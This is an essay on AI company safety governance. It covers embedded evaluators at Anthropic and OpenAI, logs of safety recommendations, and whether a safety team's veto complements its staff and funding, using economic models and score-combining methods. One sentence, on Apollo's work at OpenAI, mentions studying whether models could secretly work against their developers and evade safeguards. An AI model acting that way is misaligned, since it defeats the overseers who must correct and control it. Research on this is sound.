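On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Six days later, Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that such evaluators could follow decisions about how it builds and deploys models, talk to staff and verify that it keeps its commitments. An evaluator with that access could see a company override its safety team.

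The companies and evaluators then argued about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as October 5 both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

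METR got good terms for evaluating Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR's team began work in October. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six evaluators have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require them to remove material in narrow categories agreed in advance, but METR can complain publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.

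METR's evaluators cannot see confidential exchanges with lawyers, which could make it harder to judge the safety staff's authority. Lawyers are likely to take part when a company argues about a risky release, so METR might learn what the safety staff recommended and what the chief executive decided, but miss much of the discussion in between.

Clubic also reports that Anthropic compares METR's role to that of bank examiners, whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner, while Anthropic selected METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

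Accenture, Anthropic's first partner, is in a weaker position than METR. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Because of these ties, a critical report from Accenture would carry weight, but a favourable one should count for less than one from METR.

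OpenAI's November agreements were with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators do not get the same access as employees. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would notice. This important work doesn't cover who has the authority to stop a release.

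Apollo also cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm a finding. The restriction seriously limits checks on a safety team's authority, since a decision to override the team may leave little evidence beyond the memories of those involved.

By late November 2026, then, outsiders were working inside both companies, but none had publicly reported on whether executives follow their safety staff's advice.

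In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation requiring audits and embedded evaluators. Such a law would make it much harder for a company to end a review that had become uncomfortable.

### Records that would settle the question

The most useful record would be a log of safety recommendations. For each important decision about training, internal use or release, it would contain:

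- what the safety staff recommended, and when
- which tests they had finished and which they had not
- who made the decision
- the written reasons for any departure from the recommendation
- whether the board heard about the disagreement before the company went ahead

An auditor should compare the log with the release system's records, which would reveal any model that reached users before anyone approved it. Earlier drafts of safety reports would also help, because an executive who persuades the team to soften its conclusion doesn't have to override it. The team's requests for more time or computing power, the answers to those requests, and the reasons for replacing a head of safety would help too.

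A company could publish totals and share the details only with an auditor. It might disclose that safety staff objected to six of 40 decisions in a year, that executives overruled two of the objections, and that the board knew about both in advance. Managers could easily manipulate the totals by encouraging staff to object only in conversation, so the auditor would also need to interview staff.

American drug law sets a precedent by requiring the Food and Drug Administration, when it approves a new type of drug, to publish a summary of its review, including disagreements within the review team and how it resolved them. After the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in June 2021, its published documents showed that officials had overruled its statistical reviewers, who had found the evidence inadequate, and included both sides' reasons.

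An AI company is unlikely to voluntarily publish a record of disagreements between its executives and its safety staff. It has more to fear from such a record than a regulator does, because the disagreements would concern its own product and could come up in a lawsuit. A confidential log open to an auditor the company can't dismiss would avoid most of that risk and still let a rater learn how often executives overruled safety staff.

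## Whether authority substitutes for headcount and funding or complements them

A reader may learn that a company's head of safety can block a release but not how many people work for that person. Whether the veto makes up for a small team is really three questions:

- **Effect:** does more authority make extra safety staff less necessary, or does it make them more useful?
- **Measurement:** can a rater who doesn't know the size of a safety team use its authority as a clue?
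- **Scoring:** should a high mark for authority cancel out a low mark for resources?

Two inputs can be complements in effect even when the amount of one helps predict the amount of the other. A hospital needs both surgeons and anaesthetists to operate, but because hospitals hire them together, someone who knew the number of surgeons could make a fair guess at the number of anaesthetists. A hospital with ten surgeons and no anaesthetist shouldn't get an average score for surgery, because it can't operate.

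### What a veto is worth to someone who knows little

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from economics. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior who has the right to choose a project and a subordinate who proposes one. Each can make an effort to learn which projects are good. A superior who has learned nothing approves the proposal, because choosing a different project blindly could be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without the formal right to decide.

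Suppose the superior is a safety officer who decides how the company may release a model, and the subordinate is the team that built it. Let E be the chance that the officer learns which release plan is best, and e the chance that the developers learn which plan they prefer. Let B be the best plan's value to the officer. The developers' preferred plan is worth a fraction α of B to the officer on average, so α is 1 if the two sides want the same thing.

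If the officer has the right to decide, the officer can expect the following, before subtracting the cost of investigating:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

An informed officer chooses the best plan, and an uninformed one approves whatever the developers propose. If the developers have the right to decide, the officer can expect:

e × α × B + (1 − e) × E × B

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the value of the officer's formal authority:

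E × e × (1 − α) × B

For example, let B be 100, e be 0.8 and α be 0.5. If the officer has a 20% chance of being informed, the right to decide is worth 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 8. If that chance rises to 80%, the same right is worth 32. If the officer has no chance of being informed, it is worth nothing. Aghion and Tirole likewise conclude that authority makes a difference only when both sides are informed about the decision.

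This calculation holds each side's effort fixed. It also shows that a veto hardly matters when the developers already want what the officer wants.

### Why information takes staff

The formula supports the premise that a veto is worth more to someone with good information. The argument that authority complements headcount and funding also requires that information takes staff and money to collect, and that findings matter more when somebody can act on them.

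Gathering information takes staff. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon requires specialists, computing power and time. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior with too many subordinates has less time to investigate each one and ends up approving more of what they propose. A safety officer with too few staff is in much the same position. Urgency has a similar effect, since a superior who loses sales with every day of delay will investigate only briefly. The week of testing before GPT-4o's release is an example.

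Companies also have fewer good examples to copy for risk analysis than for governance. A company that adopted the best existing rule for every criterion used by Stelling and colleagues would score only 28% for analysing and evaluating risk, far less than for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, while AI companies may still have to develop methods for analysing risk. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. A company could therefore give its safety officer a veto fairly quickly, but the officer would have few established standards for deciding when to use it.

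Safety staff can sometimes reduce risk without authority. A filter that blocks questions about weapons reduces the danger even if the staff who built it have no say over the launch. Executives may also act on a warning because it persuades them or because they fear a lawsuit. Authority adds most when a finding would delay something executives badly want, so the case that authority complements headcount and funding is stronger for testing and review than for building safeguards.

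### A large team without power and two people with a veto

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company is about to release a dangerous model. A safety team of 200 has an 80% chance of finding the danger, and a team of two has a 10% chance. If the team finds the danger but can only advise, executives stop the release 20% of the time. If it finds the danger and has a veto, the release is stopped 95% of the time. The figure is below 100% because the veto's holder may give in or executives may find a way around it.

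| Safety team | Finds the danger | Release stops once the team finds it | Overall chance of stopping the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, advice only | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Two people with a veto | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 200 people, advice only | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| 200 people with a veto | 80% | 95% | 76% |

The veto adds 7.5 percentage points for the small team and 60 for the large one. Hiring another 198 people adds 14 points without a veto and 66.5 with one. Authority and staff are complements here, because each adds more when the other is present.

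The large team without power does better than the two people with a veto, but this depends on how often executives act on its warnings. If they acted on only one in ten, the large team would stop the release 8% of the time and the small team would do better.

Although authority and headcount are complements, a company can still make up for a somewhat smaller team with somewhat more authority. A team with a 40% chance of finding the danger and a 40% chance of stopping the release has a 16% chance of doing both, the same as the 200 advisers. But if either chance is close to zero, no increase in the other can make up for it.

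Two people would also have very little time. If the company makes 40 important decisions about its models each year and each person works 45 weeks, they have just over two weeks of one person's work for each decision. They could read the developers' report and check that the planned tests took place, but they could not run many tests of their own.

A small safety team would depend on the developers for information, and its veto might make them less forthcoming. Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate whose aims differ from the superior's may share less when the superior has the right to decide. Developers who fear a refusal might answer the safety team's questions accurately but volunteer nothing. A larger team could examine the model itself, so in this respect a veto increases the need for staff.

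Authority can also get more work out of the same staff. Suppose the safety team is now the subordinate in the model and the chief executive is the superior. If the chief executive gives the team the final decision, its members have more reason to investigate because nobody can overrule them. Authority can therefore replace some headcount, although the team's working hours are still limited.

Authority can also lead a safety team to investigate less if refusing is easy. Aghion and Tirole describe an exception in which the subordinate already knows of an option that is good for the subordinate and bad for the superior. A subordinate with the final decision may choose that option and investigate less. A safety team that refused every release would avoid blame for accidents without testing anything. Aghion and Tirole suggest ruling out such an option in advance or letting the superior veto it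 in certain circumstances. An AI company could require evidence for each refusal, or let the chief executive override refusals made without evidence.

### Relying on outside evaluators

A small team with a veto could do well if other people did the testing. Suppose the two people refuse to approve any model until outside evaluators have examined it, and the evaluators have a 60% chance of finding the danger. If the two groups search independently, at least one group finds it 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 64% of the time. With the veto, the company stops the release about 61% of the time, compared with 76% for the team of 200.

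This case relies on the superior withholding approval by default. In Aghion and Tirole's main model, an uninformed superior approves proposals because even a disappointing project is no worse than none. They note that if one of the possible projects would do the superior real harm, the superior can instead withhold approval until the subordinate provides evidence that rules out that project. This works only if the superior can verify the evidence.

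An officer who must approve every release could make developers pay for outside tests. Those tests would give the officer information that the officer's own staff could not collect, which is the best argument that authority can substitute for headcount.

But the company would still need enough specialists to do the work, even though outside evaluators would employ many of them. Raters who counted only the company's own safety staff would therefore understate the number of people checking its models.

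Current arrangements with evaluators may not support such a small team. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, two companies said the longest continuous access they gave an evaluator before a release was between two and three weeks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind let evaluators send more queries than ordinary customers could, but still capped the number. OpenAI also has the final say on which findings appear in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models.

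The timing of the tests is a bigger problem. OpenAI told the Institute that evaluators finished their tests only after many of its teams were already using the model. A veto based on those tests could have stopped a public release but would have come too late to prevent harm inside the company. These answers date from before evaluators began working inside OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026, which may improve both access and timing. However, METR's group at Anthropic and Apollo's group at OpenAI each have only six people.

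The companies' written commitments were weaker still in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) contains SaferAI's scores for how well five companies' frameworks provided for outside testers to search for unknown dangers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all scored 0% for the testers' expertise. OpenAI had the highest overall score for outside searches, at 3%. Companies did use outside testers at the time, but their frameworks did not clearly promise the help a two-person team would have needed.

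The two people would also have to understand the evaluators' reports and notice what the evaluators had not tested. They might manage this at a company that releases one model a year, but they would soon have trouble keeping up at one that is constantly training new models and giving its own staff access to them.

### The only staff number in the survey

In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to name each technical safety team, describe its work and give its approximate number of full-time technical staff. It asked them to count each person once and to distinguish work on the immediate safety of products from longer-term research.

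Z.ai was the only one of the five responding companies to give a headcount. It reported "10+" technical staff in its Safety Center, which works on product safety, such as preventing users from getting around a model's restrictions. OpenAI named two leaders and listed teams and projects. Anthropic described several teams and linked to their work, and Meta named two teams. Google DeepMind apparently left the question blank.

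Z.ai's figure of "10+" safety staff could mean 11 people or 100, and a single figure this vague can't be used to test whether companies with stronger safety authority also employ more safety staff. Z.ai also has no published safety framework, so there is little written authority to compare with that figure.

A safety team's authority might still be a useful clue to its headcount and funding if companies that take safety seriously tend to provide all three. But a company can write a rule about its safety officer at almost no cost, whereas it has to pay staff. In SaferAI's ratings, some of the best marks for authority went to G42 and Naver, whose safety teams are probably much smaller than OpenAI's. A rater who estimated team sizes from written powers could easily rank these companies in the wrong order.

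Completed tests are a better clue to resources because they indicate the rough minimum of people and computing power a company must have had. The Institute grades them in its risk assessment domain, where Z.ai received an F despite having a dedicated team, and Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+.

Complete staff numbers would also have problems. The survey question covers technical staff, so it could leave out a risk officer, an auditor or a lawyer who might help stop a release. A company could also raise its total by moving engineers into a team with "safety" in its name. OpenAI's merger of safety and research in July 2026 would make its safety staff especially hard to count. It would be more useful for companies to disclose how many of the safety team's planned tests were finished before each release, and why any were dropped.

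Staff numbers are a poor clue to authority. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by using questionnaires, looking at whom decisions benefit, counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, and finding out whom people in the organisation court. They warn that the count of overrulings needs correcting, because people don't bother to propose what they expect their superiors to reject. To find out whom people court, a rater could ask developers whom they consult before setting a launch date. If they talk to the safety team only after announcing the date, the team probably has little real authority, whatever its size.

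### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose Company A scores 90 for authority and 10 for resources, and Company B scores 50 for each. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is 50 for both companies. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores multiplied together, is √(90 × 10) = 30 for Company A and 50 for Company B. The minimum, or lower score, is 10 for Company A and 50 for Company B.

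| Way of combining | Company A | Company B | A with 10 more points for resources | A with 10 more points for authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 50 | 50 | 55 | 55 |
| Geometric mean | 30 | 50 | 42 | 32 |
| Minimum | 10 | 50 | 20 | 10 |

Researchers who rank countries have the same problem. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, published by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains how to combine separate measures into one score. It compares arithmetic and geometric means using two countries scored on four measures. One country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on everything. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the geometric mean is about 2.1 for the uneven country and 6 for the even one.

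The handbook also points out that a geometric mean gives countries more reason to improve where they are weakest. Similarly, Company A would gain about 12 points by improving its resources and less than 2 by improving its authority. Under the arithmetic mean, it would gain 5 points either way and would probably choose the cheaper improvement, which would usually be writing another paragraph about the safety officer's powers.

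If authority and staff are complements in their effects, the arithmetic mean is hard to defend. Using the minimum overcorrects, because Company A would get the same result whether it scored 10 or 90 for authority. The geometric mean is the best of the three because it lets a high score partly offset a low one but still penalises a serious gap. It also resembles the earlier calculation, which multiplied the chance of finding a danger by the chance of acting on it.

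A rater who considers authority more important can give it more weight in a geometric mean. But authority would need about 73% of the weight, nearly three times as much as resources, for Company A to score the same as Company B.

But the geometric mean also magnifies mistakes in the low score. SaferAI's scale has a step from 10% to 25%, and careful scorers can disagree by a step. If Company A deserved 25 for resources instead of 10, its geometric mean would rise from 30 to 47, while its arithmetic mean would rise only from 50 to 57.5. Raters also know least about resources, so the least reliable score could have the most influence on the result. The geometric mean is also somewhat less precise than it looks, because a score of 10 doesn't mean that a company has a tenth of the staff it needs.

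Raters could deal with this by publishing results under more than one method. A European Commission report on composite indicators has a chapter on uncertainty and sensitivity analysis, which tests how much results change when researchers make different choices. If a company comes second under the arithmetic mean and sixth under the geometric mean, readers should know that before relying on its rank.

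### How reviewers treat teams and powers

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a little credit for their safety teams when grading the companies on safety frameworks. Z.ai received a D- in this domain in both the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, while Alibaba Cloud rose from an F to a D-. Alibaba Cloud's team may have helped it improve, but the reviewers had also seen new evidence, and the panel had gained a member.

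The credit for the teams, whatever its exact size, cannot have made much difference to the overall scores. A D- corresponds to a domain score below 1.0, and the overall score is the average of six domains. Even if the teams accounted for a company's whole score in this domain, they added less than 0.17 to its overall score, on a scale where an A is worth 4. Without that credit, both companies would still have finished ahead of xAI.

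xAI nevertheless received a D for its safety framework, slightly better than either of them, despite having no evident safety team and no defined decision-maker. It has at least published a framework, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not. In this domain, a weak published framework was worth more than a safety team without one.

The Institute's advice also varies by company. It recommends that xAI build a safety team, while its recommendations for OpenAI and Google DeepMind include changing who can make decisions but not adding safety staff.

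The Institute's summary of the reviewers' remarks does not establish that they consider authority and staff complements. They tell each company to add what it most obviously lacks, but they might make the same recommendations if they valued authority and staff independently. The summary contains no statement that a veto is worth more at a company with a large team, or that new researchers achieve little at a company whose executives ignore them, either of which would show that the reviewers saw the two as complements. The 2024 rubric by Alaga and colleagues comes closer, with its warning that well-resourced people may fail without autonomy.

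The Institute says it looks for several layers of review, so that no single failure can defeat a company's risk management. Two people with a veto and no other checks would fit this standard poorly, because the company would depend on them to catch every problem. The standard is therefore a reason not to rely on authority alone, though the Institute does not apply it to team size.

The Institute averages its scores for the six domains, so a company can make up for poor governance with good testing, which depends heavily on staff and computing power. This allows more substitution than the Institute's advice suggests. SaferAI's averages work in a similar way. But neither organisation claims that either authority or staff can replace the other.

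### Should one criterion cover both?

SaferAI's criterion for a risk officer with sufficient resources combines authority and resources. *Risk Governance*, the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 score sheet, has no separate criterion for the safety team's size or budget.

Other documents also combine authority and resources. According to the Future of Life Institute, a voluntary Chinese standard on AI risk management has a single article on whether senior leaders set clear policies, provide enough resources and assign responsibilities. The Seoul commitments, which Mistral has signed, mention roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources together.

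As with the 2024 rubric's empowerment grade, the objection is that a single score hides whether a safety team lacks authority or resources. Readers can't tell from Anthropic's 75% whether the company should give its risk officer more independence or more staff. OpenAI's many safety researchers did not raise its score on this measure because its framework did not describe an executive risk officer.

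A defender of the combined criterion could reply that neither half can be judged alone. An officer who only advises on policy may need three assistants, while one who must approve every release may need dozens of researchers, so a rater can't judge whether the resources are sufficient without knowing the officer's powers. And strong powers deserve little credit if the officer has no staff.

This reply is right about the value of authority and resources, but it doesn't justify recording them as one number. A doctor needs both height and weight to judge whether a patient is overweight, but records them separately. A rater could likewise give one score for the officer's powers and another for whether the officer has enough resources to use them, then combine the two.

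SaferAI already scores outside testers' expertise separately from whether they have enough time and resources, even though experts with no time would find very little. Scoring the risk officer's authority and resources separately would therefore be a small change to its method. The European code of practice also puts responsibilities and resources in separate measures.

Companies that do not disclose their resources are harder to score. A rater could report a range, which would be more honest than a zero or a guess. If a company scored 90 for authority and its resources could plausibly score anything from 10 to 90, its combined score under a geometric mean would be 30 to 90. A company with a well-staffed safety team could then narrow the range by answering the survey question that only Z.ai answered with a number. Scoring undisclosed resources as zero would be unfair to a company with a large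 team, and would make its combined score zero regardless of its score for authority. Guessing resources from the officer's powers would again rely on the weak clue that raters should avoid.
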